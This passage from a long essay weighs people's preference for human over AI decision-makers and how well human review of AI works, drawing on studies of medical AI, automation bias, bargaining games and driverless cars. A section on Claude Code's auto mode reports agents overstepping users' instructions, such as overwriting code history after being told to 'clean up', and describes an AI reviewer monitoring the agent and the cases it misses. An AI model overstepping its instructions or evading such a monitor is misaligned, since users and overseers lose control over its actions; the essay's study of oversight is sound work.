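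The reply also describes an experiment in which participants chose among providers that varied in all three respects. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 87% and price from $20 to $60. Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But participants differed greatly. The average score for a machine was about −30 with a standard deviation of 52, so if the scores followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the machine.

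Pezzo and Beckstead's result counts against the idea that patients ignore evidence. Longoni's shows that many would still give up some accuracy to have a human. Suppose Ruth's father would give up three percentage points. He would choose a surgeon who is right 84% of the time over an AI that is right 86% of the time, but not over one that is right 88% of the time. His preference is as consistent as Helen's willingness to accept a three-point lower chance of survival to keep her voice. But Helen could say what she was getting in return, whereas Ruth's father, if all he wants is the right operation, would get nothing for the accuracy he gives up.

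Longoni and colleagues think patients want attention to their particular case. They call the worry that AI will overlook what is unusual about a person "uniqueness neglect". Resistance to AI was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. The worry is about accuracy, and it can be correct. Suppose five patients in 100 have unusual conditions. An AI chooses correctly for 90% of the ordinary patients but only 50% of the unusual ones, or 88% overall. A surgeon chooses correctly for 84% of both groups. The AI has the better overall record, but an unusual patient should choose the surgeon.

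The other 95 patients should choose the AI, though many of them may feel just as unusual. The surgeon's record is also an average, and a surgeon can overlook an odd case too. Longoni and colleagues found that the worry disappeared when the patient was somebody else. That is suspicious, because each participant is somebody else to the others, so the AI can't be good enough for other people but too crude for every participant.

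### Judging advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that distinguishes bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who have to accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content. Decision-makers preferred human advice, though less so when the matter had little to do with them. Lu and colleagues similarly found that people's preference for AI was stronger in their stated attitudes than in their behaviour.

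Someone who only rates a diet plan loses nothing if it is bad, but someone about to follow it has to worry about errors she can't see, and may want a person she can question or complain to. The decision-makers' caution may therefore be instrumentally rational, or it may be a prejudice that appears only when something is at stake. The meta-analysis doesn't settle which, but it suggests that a company asking users to rate its agent's sample answers will overestimate how many users would act on them.

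Labels can change even a bystander's opinion. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain asked 84 graduate students of clinical psychology to rate excerpts from therapy conversations, three from human therapists and three from a version of ChatGPT. Without labels, the students rated the AI's text higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. The researchers then swapped the labels, and the students gave higher ratings to the AI's text, which they believed came from a human. Finally, the researchers revealed the true sources, and the students rated the human therapists higher on all three qualities.

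The round with swapped labels is weak evidence that labels affected the students' choice, because they had already preferred the AI's text without any label. The final round is stronger evidence, because they switched to the human's text once they knew who wrote it. But by then they also knew that the researchers had misled them, and as future therapists they had a professional interest in the outcome.

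Whether the students made a mistake depends on what they were rating. A sentence about the symptoms of depression is as correct from a machine as from a therapist. A student who could check it had no reason to change her rating because of its source, and one who couldn't check it had only the source's reliability to go by. But an expression of empathy such as "I can see how hard this has been" is a claim about the speaker, and it may be true of a therapist and false of a program that produces the same words. A patient who values it less from a machine may have understood it correctly.

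### When people would rather deal with a machine

Having no person on the other side can also be an advantage. *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* (Vereckey) reports research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. They asked 965 people to imagine explaining a large credit card debt to an adviser. Most preferred a human if the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, but not if it came from frivolous spending. In another experiment, people described a real embarrassing problem of their own. They tried to justify themselves 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% of the time when writing to an AI.

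This preference can serve a person's goals, because an adviser who hears the real cause of a debt can give better advice. It can also rest on a false belief. A client who doesn't know that staff read the conversations may confess to the people she was trying to avoid. As So points out, the advantage is lost if the client fears that a human will eventually see the information.

People may also turn to AI because a person can let them down. In three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found that people preferred delegating to AI rather than to humans, especially when the decision could lead to losses. They connect this with social risk, the risk of depending on another person's choices. Making the decision process transparent increased delegation to humans but not to AI, which would make sense if people mainly needed reassurance about the human.

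*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* studied a trust game, in which one player can hand money to another and hope to get a fair share back. Participants trusted humans less than a machine, even after the researchers accounted for how participants expected others to behave. This was partly because they disliked being betrayed. Being cheated by a person may hurt more than losing the same sum to a machine, and it isn't a mistake to want to avoid that hurt.

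But people don't always expect better treatment from a machine. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes games in which participants cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. They expected it to be selfish, and both sides lost money as a result. The AI in these games acted for someone else, whereas in Candrian and Scherer's studies it acted for the participant. An agent whose maker earns commission acts partly for the user and partly for its maker, so a user who chooses it because she thinks software can't betray her may be wrong.

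### Sorting the motives

We can learn more about why Ruth's father wants a human surgeon by changing one thing about the AI and seeing whether he then accepts it than by asking him. If asked, he might say "I'd feel safer," which fits almost any motive.

| Possible motive | What to change |
|---|---|
| He doubts that the AI is accurate | Show him the AI's and the surgeon's records on the same kind of case |
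| He wants attention to his own case | Have the AI ask about his circumstances and show how his answers affect its choice |
| He wants a person who can understand the decision or answer for it | Have a named doctor explain the AI's choice and take responsibility for it |
| He simply dislikes machines | Make all these changes and see whether he still refuses |

If the records change his mind, his preference was instrumental. It was reasonable if he had never seen any figures, and it rested on a false belief if the AI was better all along. If he rejects the AI because it once gave him bad directions, he is judging it on the wrong task. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people judge an AI by its errors on a different task. They had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops needed, with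 the option of delegating either prediction to an AI. People had a good rule for one of the crops. They delegated that prediction less to an AI that made it as well as possible if the AI made systematic errors on the other crop, even though the tasks were unrelated by design. Outside the laboratory, failure at one task sometimes does help predict failure at another. An AI that gives bad directions might also be bad at booking an ambulance, though the directions are poor evidence about its skill at surgery.

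A wish for individual attention is also instrumental if he thinks it will lead to a better choice of operation. But his answers must affect that choice. Longoni and colleagues removed resistance by presenting the AI's care as personalised, and a company could use the same words for a system that doesn't use the answers. If he would want someone to listen even if it made no difference to the choice, he values being listened to for its own sake. The hospital could then give him half an hour with the surgeon and still let the AI choose the procedure.

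People who want a helper they can understand may overrate how well they understand human helpers. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because they feel algorithms are hard to understand and partly because they have an illusion of understanding how doctors decide. We can check this by asking Ruth's father to explain, step by step, how a surgeon would choose between two operations. If he can't, his own understanding is no reason to prefer the surgeon. He may still reasonably want someone who can answer his questions afterwards, or who will face consequences if the choice was careless.

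According to NYU's Stern School of Business, resistance to the AI disappeared when a physician gave additional input. This result is hard to interpret because the physician might have been catching errors, noticing what was unusual about the patient, or taking responsibility. A hospital could separate these by offering some patients a doctor who explains and answers for the AI's choice but can't change it, and others an anonymous doctor they never meet who can change it. If Ruth's father would accept only the first doctor, he wants someone answerable. If he would accept only the second, he wants a check on the AI, and he needs to know whether the doctor actually catches errors.

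Some people will refuse the AI whatever the hospital changes. They may simply dislike machines, but they may also disbelieve the figures or think it morally wrong for a machine to make such a decision. The hospital can test further by offering a surgeon who will only read out the AI's choice. Someone who knowingly accepts this objects only to hearing the decision from a machine. If they refuse but can't name anything that a human would do better, they may just dislike machines. By Hume's standard such a dislike is no more irrational than disliking the taste of coriander, but it isn't a judgement about safety.

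## How to check whether human review works, and what it costs

A doctor who can overrule an AI protects Ruth's father only if the doctor overrules it when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. The approval button on Ruth's agent works only if the person using it has the same two skills. Experiments since 2024 have measured both, and in most of them people let serious errors through or spoiled good proposals.

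### When people change good proposals

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people bargain in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games of nine turns. Each game offered a different kind of help from the same AI model, which players could use or ignore on any turn:

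- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change before submitting it.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Afterwards, 44% of participants said they would want the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI. But only the delegate seemed to make groups better off. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the greatest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points (0.084 on Zhu and colleagues' scale), to the coach by 2.6 and to the adviser by 0.6.

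Even the delegate's effect is uncertain. If the delegate had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). Zhu and colleagues made three such comparisons, which made a chance finding more likely. Correcting for this raised the figure to 10%, above the usual 5% threshold.

All three games used the same model, so Zhu and colleagues looked at what players did with its suggestions to explain the difference. The AI tended to propose larger trades than people do. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Players who consulted the coach usually ignored it. They revised 31% of their draft offers and kept 96% of their original answers to other players' offers. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter", which weakened the AI's good offers so much that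 the trading looked much as it does without AI.

Their own figures suggest that editing caused only a small part of the loss. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help created almost as much value as the delegate's, 3.20 per trade compared with 3.29, and there were about as many of them. Nearly 90% of the difference in total value between the adviser and delegate games came from offers that players wrote without any AI. These offers were better and more numerous in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' bolder offers improved trading for everyone, though they couldn't confirm this.

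The experiment gives several reasons to doubt that the preference for the adviser was irrational. The instructions deliberately didn't reveal that the AI bargained better than people, so players had no particular reason to trust it with a move they couldn't take back. Players who wanted a delegate whose moves they could veto weren't offered one. The AI also took more than ten seconds to respond, in turns that lasted only 60 seconds. This left players less time to read the adviser's suggestion or revise a draft, but it didn't affect the delegate, which submitted its moves directly. Some of the delegate's advantage may therefore be due to the slow interface.

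The players who delegated may not have been the ones who benefited, either. Access to the delegate raised individual gains, but by an amount that could easily be due to chance. In the delegate games, players who never let the AI make an offer earned slightly more than those who did, perhaps because the better bargainers preferred to play for themselves. People who propose small, even trades may also be trying to seem fair, which has no value in a single game with strangers but does among colleagues who will bargain again.

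Zhu and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to algorithm aversion, but they didn't offer players a human delegate for comparison.

Giving people a real part in the work needn't reduce performance much if the AI adapts to them. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people caught moving targets alongside an AI for a shared score. When they compared two versions of the AI, they chose the one that ignored them and maximised its own catch only 20% to 23% of the time. They chose one of the more considerate versions 62% to 65% of the time, and teams with that version scored about as well as teams with the version that ignored people.

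### How many dangerous actions people stop

The players in the bargaining game were trying to improve proposals, but most people who want an approval button on an agent want it to stop harmful actions. The largest test of whether it does comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A badly chosen command can delete a customer database, so Claude Code used to ask users to approve most actions.

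For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated check stopped 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate did not fall.

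Testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed, while the check stopped 800 that testers approved. Adding human review to the check would therefore have increased the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that doesn't keep stopping for permission gets more done. When it announced the study, it also announced that the automated check would replace approval requests by default for most individual users. The testers had little at stake, because they were working in an environment set up for the study and the command couldn't damage anything of theirs. A developer might look harder at a command that could wipe out her own work.

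But real users don't seem to look very hard. They approve 97% of requests, and 62% have at some point skipped the requests entirely or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But given the testers' results as well, ordinary users are unlikely to catch anything close to 89%, which would require them to be six and a half times as good as the testers.

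Anthropic wrote in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The company tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions while working for employees, and the check missed 17% of them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

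The planted commands were also recognisably dangerous without any context, so the study doesn't show how well people or the check detect an action that is harmful only because of something the user knows. For example, without information about her brother-in-law's lunches, no automated check would flag Ruth's new train as too slow.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them but only 3% of single actions. Plans are probably easier to judge than commands, which is a reason to ask people to approve plans instead. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have done harm, and a user may reject a plan because she has thought of something better.

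### A reviewer that is also an AI

Auto mode moved review from the user to another AI model, which decides whether the user authorised each risky action. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations of what it is doing. Anthropic left these out so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, a protection that a human reviewer doesn't have.

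If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can also choose to go back to approving actions themselves. They have given up control over individual actions, but a human still has final authority.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the agent and its reviewer were both Claude models in the March version, so they might make the same mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says to "clean up" the code hasn't necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten. An agent that overreaches has often misread its instructions in the same way.

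### What the catch rates are worth

Ruth's ticket swaps give an idea of what these catch rates mean in money. By the earlier formula, reviewing a swap adds 6c − 8f − r dollars, where c is the catch rate, f the share of good swaps refused and r the cost of reviewing. If f is 0.03, as before, the gains are:

| Reviewer | c | Gain before the cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 0.17 | $0.78 |
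| Testers on average | 0.136 | $0.58 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 0.05 | $0.06 |
| Automated check | 0.89 | $5.10 |

At $20 an hour, the average tester's review would be worth its cost only if it took less than about 1 minute 44 seconds. After 50 requests, it would have to take less than 11 seconds, which is barely enough time to read two timetables.

The value of f is an assumption, because the study didn't measure how often testers refused harmless commands. It is probably not far off for ordinary users, who refuse 3% of all actions. Since most actions are harmless, they can't be refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones. The automated check may have a lower f. The March version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions when Anthropic tried it on 10,000 of its employees' actions. With f at 0.004, the check's gain would be $5.31. The catch rates come from software commands, not train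 tickets, and the same people might be much better at spotting a bad choice of train.

The formula also applies if Ruth still reviews swaps that the automated check has passed. Suppose she adds as little as the testers did, stopping six more bad swaps in every 1,053. She would gain about three cents per proposal, but if she also refused 3% of the good swaps that passed the check, she would lose about 23 cents. Overall, she would be 20 cents worse off per proposal, before counting her time.

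### What experienced users do

Experienced users are more likely than new ones to let agents run without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code users that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%.

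Experienced users nevertheless step in more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), users with about ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic thinks this is because beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong.

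We would expect the two figures to rise together, because someone who approves every step can correct the agent whenever it asks and so has less need to interrupt. The rise may also have other causes. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which go wrong more often, and people who found the agent annoying may have given up before their hundredth session. The study doesn't show whether the interruptions come in time, or whether they prevent more harm than approvals did.

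Interruption has the advantage that people do it for a reason, whereas approval requests arrive even when nothing is wrong, which is nearly always the case. But interruption works only while someone is watching, and only for actions that person can stop halfway or undo.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Many people assume that the two together will do better than either alone, and the 81% in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted both to read their scans may have thought so.

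Success in the first comparison doesn't guarantee success in the second, though it's easy to confuse the two. Suppose a surgeon chooses the right operation for 84% of patients, an AI for 90%, and the surgeon with the AI's advice for 87%. A hospital that compares the surgeon with and without the AI will find an improvement of three points. But more patients would have had the right operation if the surgeon had always accepted the AI's choice.

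Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older software that could classify or predict but not write. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for studies of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and agents. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

| | People with AI compared with people alone | People with AI compared with the better of the two alone |
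|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 analysis | +0.53 | −0.35 |

The figures are in standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a random result from the human-AI teams in the newer studies would beat a random result from people alone about 65% of the time, but would beat one from whichever does better alone, people or AI, only about 40% of the time.

Better AI hasn't removed the problem, but the second comparison is weaker evidence against teams than it looks. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the team is measured against whichever of the human or the AI did better in each experiment, even if that was by luck. And someone who has to choose in advance may not know which will do better, so a team can be a sensible choice even if it is never the best one.

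Results also vary widely around the averages. Teams did better where people and AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this may reflect other differences between the studies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of expert quiz players and AI agents did beat both the experts and the AI. The players rejected correct suggestions in 3.7% of the cases where they could have benefited, and accepted misleading ones in 1.5%. They were experts at the task and could choose when to use the AI, whereas someone approving her thirtieth request of the afternoon may not be an expert or want to do the review.

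### Doctors who ignore good advice

Researchers have studied human control over AI most closely in medicine, which is also where Ruth's father has most to lose. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors diagnose written cases better with access to the model behind a chatbot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 doctors who took part. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

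One explanation was that doctors didn't know how to question the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a version in which the doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The seventy doctors in the study scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI.

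So a better procedure can recover most of what doctors were losing. Even then, their scores weren't significantly different from that of the AI alone, which was 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures). Everett and colleagues also noticed that when doctors went first, the AI's supposedly independent opinion seemed to drift towards theirs, which would make it less valuable as a second opinion.

Written cases don't reproduce the pressure of patients waiting to be seen. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. The staff were clinical officers, who have three years' training and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. About half of them had an AI that read their notes as they wrote and warned them of possible mistakes. They were free to ignore the warnings.

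Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this could be due to chance. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

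These clinicians had the authority that many patients want a human to have, and according to the panel they mostly used it badly. This doesn't show that patients would have recovered more often if the clinicians had followed the AI. Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, and the panel judged the advice rather than its effects.

Radiologists have made the same mistake. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which an AI model outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy. Seeing the model's readings did not improve their performance on average, because they gave those readings too little weight.

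### Doctors who accept bad advice

People also rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

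Automation bias can make experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

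Training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice, while the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI voluntarily, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

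That trial compared doctors who got bad AI advice with doctors who got good AI advice, not with doctors who got none. The misled doctors scored 73.3%, close to the 74% and 75% that doctors without AI scored in the two American trials. The cases and doctors were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but part of the 14-point gap is probably help that the misled doctors didn't get rather than harm from the bad advice.

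Both experiments also used AI that was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. The harm from automation bias depends on how often the AI errs as well as how often people accept its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 readings, a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. That is a tenth of the AI's errors but 0.2% of all readings, and AI help improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors worse.

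A doctor who can't tell good AI advice from bad will ignore some good advice and accept some bad advice, whatever her general attitude to AI. Telling her to trust the AI more will lead her to ignore less good advice but accept more bad advice. Ruth's father needs a doctor who can tell when the AI is wrong, and a doctor's seniority or confidence is weak evidence that she can.

### Who gets the blame

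A reviewer who misses most errors may still be held responsible for them. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails as a whole, the nearest human may absorb the moral and legal responsibility, whether or not anyone intended this.

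Suppose a bank asks Dana to approve 2,000 payments a day that its agents have prepared. In an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each. If 20 of the payments are harmful and she catches 5% of them, like the testers who had already seen 50 requests, she stops one and approves the other 19. When a customer complains, the bank can say that Dana approved the payment, although it gave her a job that nobody could do well.

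The arrangement can also make payments less safe. If the bank's engineers believe Dana will catch the agents' mistakes, they have less reason to prevent them.

Some professions oversee automation better. Airlines train pilots in how automated systems fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve changes that less experienced colleagues make with AI. A senior engineer can understand what she is approving, but if AI triples the number of changes, she will have a third of the time for each.

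### Testing a reviewer

A company that relies on Dana can test her by copying Anthropic's method, occasionally showing her a harmful payment that can't go through and counting how many she stops. It should plant these late in the day as well as early, and not so often that she starts looking for them. With 100 planted payments, a catch rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish her from an automated check that catches 89%.

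The company should also count the good payments she refuses, which the Anthropic study left out, because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. Some of the planted payments should be ones that only someone with Dana's knowledge would question, such as a payment to a supplier she knows has closed. If she catches those and the automated check doesn't, the bank has a reason to keep her and knows which payments to send her. It should also test the agents without any reviewer, because their error rate determines how many errors a reviewer could catch.

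Ruth can't plant bad bookings for herself, but she can look back over a month of requests. If she refused one bad booking and approved four that she later regretted, she caught one in five. That estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out bad bookings she never noticed.

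## How to decide whether the preference limits deployment

Suppose the bank tests Dana and finds that she stops 14% of harmful payments, while an automated check stops 89%. Many customers still want a person to approve their payments. The bank then has to decide how much weight to give that preference.

It could treat the wish as a constraint, a requirement that a deployment must meet even when breaking it would bring better results. Dana would then stay regardless of her catch rate.

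The bank could also weigh customers' wish for human approval against its other costs and benefits. Suppose Dana costs $5,000 a month and prevents $1,000 of fraud that the check would miss. If 1,000 customers each value her approval at $2 a month, her work is worth $3,000 and the bank should do without her. With 3,000 such customers, her work is worth $7,000 and she should stay.

Or the bank could treat the wish as a bias to correct, by showing customers both catch rates and counting only those who still want Dana. If 2,500 of the 3,000 customers wanted her only because they assumed she caught nearly everything, her value drops to $2,000.

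### When to defer to a better judge

The most familiar argument for a constraint is that people have authority over their own affairs. In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's can be justified. He holds that a person should still sometimes let another's judgement replace her own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his test for when. If she would comply better with the reasons she already has by following someone's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly, that is normally enough to give the directives authority over her.

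The directives then replace a person's own weighing of those reasons. A diabetic whose pump calculates insulin doses better than she can will lose the benefit if she adjusts each dose according to how she feels. The test also applies separately to each kind of decision, so the pump's authority over her doses doesn't extend to what she cooks.

Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A team of psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, and a friend might choose a better present for Ruth's father than she would, but the man and Ruth should each make these choices themselves. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thought people partly create what is valuable in their lives through their projects, commitments and relationships. The exception covers Ruth's letter to her sister but not her electricity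 bill.

A stricter defender of self-rule would reject the test. Robert Paul Wolff argued that rational people must act on their own moral assessment every time, so they can never owe anyone obedience. Raz replied that deferring can itself be an exercise of judgement. In a passage Kirby quotes, Raz compares following an authority to taking advice or using a technical device, and says that "one's ultimate self-reliance is preserved". Someone who has studied an agent's record and lets it book her flights is still relying on her own judgement about whether to trust it.

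That reply works only if Ruth can judge the agent's record. Raz wrote in 2006 that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, although Kirby finds other passages in Raz's work that suggest the opposite. On the 2006 view, an agent with an excellent but secret record has no authority over Ruth, so a company that wants her to defer to the agent must publish its record.

Stephen Darwall objected that the test makes authority too easy to acquire. A client may earn more by following her financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she follow them. Raz could answer that the adviser's instructions apply only if the client wants to make money, or that running her own life falls under his exception. He also denied that a duty to follow directives gives anyone a right to demand obedience. On all three answers, a better record may give Ruth a reason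 to hand over a decision without giving the company a right to take it from her.

A deployer could also pass the test by making its customers worse at deciding. If an airline's website is so confusing that passengers get better flights by letting the airline's AI agent choose, they have a reason to use the agent, but the airline has hardly earned authority over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nathan Adams's proposal that an authority must also be trustworthy and accept the responsibility that comes with its power.

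### Working through the driverless car

Martin wants to keep driving although he crashes more often than the software would. His case tests how far people's authority over their own affairs extends, because his driving also affects other people.

There is evidence that software can drive more safely than people. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They estimated that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. However, Waymo employed most of the researchers, and the estimate depends on very few crashes because serious ones are rare. Fatal crashes are even rarer, and if human drivers have one per 100 million miles, a fleet must cover about 300 million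 miles without one before we can be 95% confident that it is no worse.

Martin might also object that he is better than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and reckless ones. Suppose such drivers cover 5% of the miles and have a third of the serious crashes. Everyone else then has serious crashes at 70% of the average rate (two-thirds of the crashes over 95% of the miles). Software with 15% of the average rate would still have only about a fifth as many serious crashes per mile as these more careful drivers. The objection shrinks the software's advantage but doesn't remove it. A better objection is that Martin's car isn't a Waymo taxi and doesn't keep to the roads that Waymo chose.

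Suppose that on Martin's roads, the software in his own car would still cause only one serious injury a year for every 1,000 drivers, while drivers like him cause two. By Raz's test, he should let the software brake and steer. He could invoke the exception and say that driving himself matters more to him than driving well. That may hold for the risk to himself, as it does for a mountaineer. But it can't settle whether he should put a cyclist at greater risk, since she has reasons of her own and gains nothing from his enjoyment.

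By driving themselves, 100,000 drivers like Martin cause 100 extra serious injuries a year. If half the victims are other people, that is 50 injuries to others, or 0.0005 per driver. A carmaker that treats the drivers' preference as a constraint gives them all a steering wheel and accepts those injuries. One that treats it as a bias shows them the figures first, and some will hand over the driving. Treating it as a cost means putting a price on the harm. At $400,000 per serious injury, each driver's extra risk to others comes to 0.0005 × $400,000, or $200 a year. An insurer could charge Martin that amount, and he would drive himself only if doing so was worth more than $200 a year to him.

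Money doesn't undo an injury, so the cyclist may want a ban instead. Martin can reply that his driving now costs others only $400 a year on these figures, that it would cost them no more even if the software never crashed, and that nobody thinks he wrongs them now. But whether a risk to others is acceptable depends partly on how easily one could avoid imposing it. Before cars had headlights, anyone who drove at night had to do without them, but today that is reckless. The case for letting Martin drive on public roads will therefore weaken as safe software becomes cheap, though he could still drive on a private track.

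### Respect for people who are being judged

Unlike Martin, Ruth's father and people who apply for loans are subject to someone else's decision. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that in at least some grave cases such people have a right to a human decision, even if an AI would reach the same conclusion as a human expert.

Susienka's argument starts from recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed as human moral agents. She argues that the relationship between a judge and a defendant facing life in prison, or between a doctor and a patient, requires somebody to understand what the decision means for that person's life, endorse it and carry its weight. In her view, an AI can't do this because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. It also isn't enough for a judge to read out the AI's conclusion without making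 it her own.

One objection is that a wrong sentence also fails to respect the defendant. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 30 people in 1,000 and an AI wrongly imprisons 20. The ten extra people in prison might have preferred less recognition and more accuracy. Susienka admits that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but she wants people to acknowledge what they give up by choosing it. She therefore accepts that recognition can be outweighed, so her argument doesn't support an absolute constraint.

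Human judges don't always provide recognition, either. A judge who spends three minutes on a case may give the defendant less attention than a careful clerk would. If people are owed recognition, a law that requires only a human signature doesn't secure it. Susienka similarly thinks that human supervisors of AI will seldom overrule it because they are under pressure to conform.

Helen is less convincing when she complains that an AI would judge her from data about other people, because she assumes we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Her 88% chance of survival was calculated from other patients, and it was the best information she had about her own case. Human doctors generalise from other patients too. A better complaint is that a system may use too few facts about the person, as an AI would if it never asked whether Helen sings.

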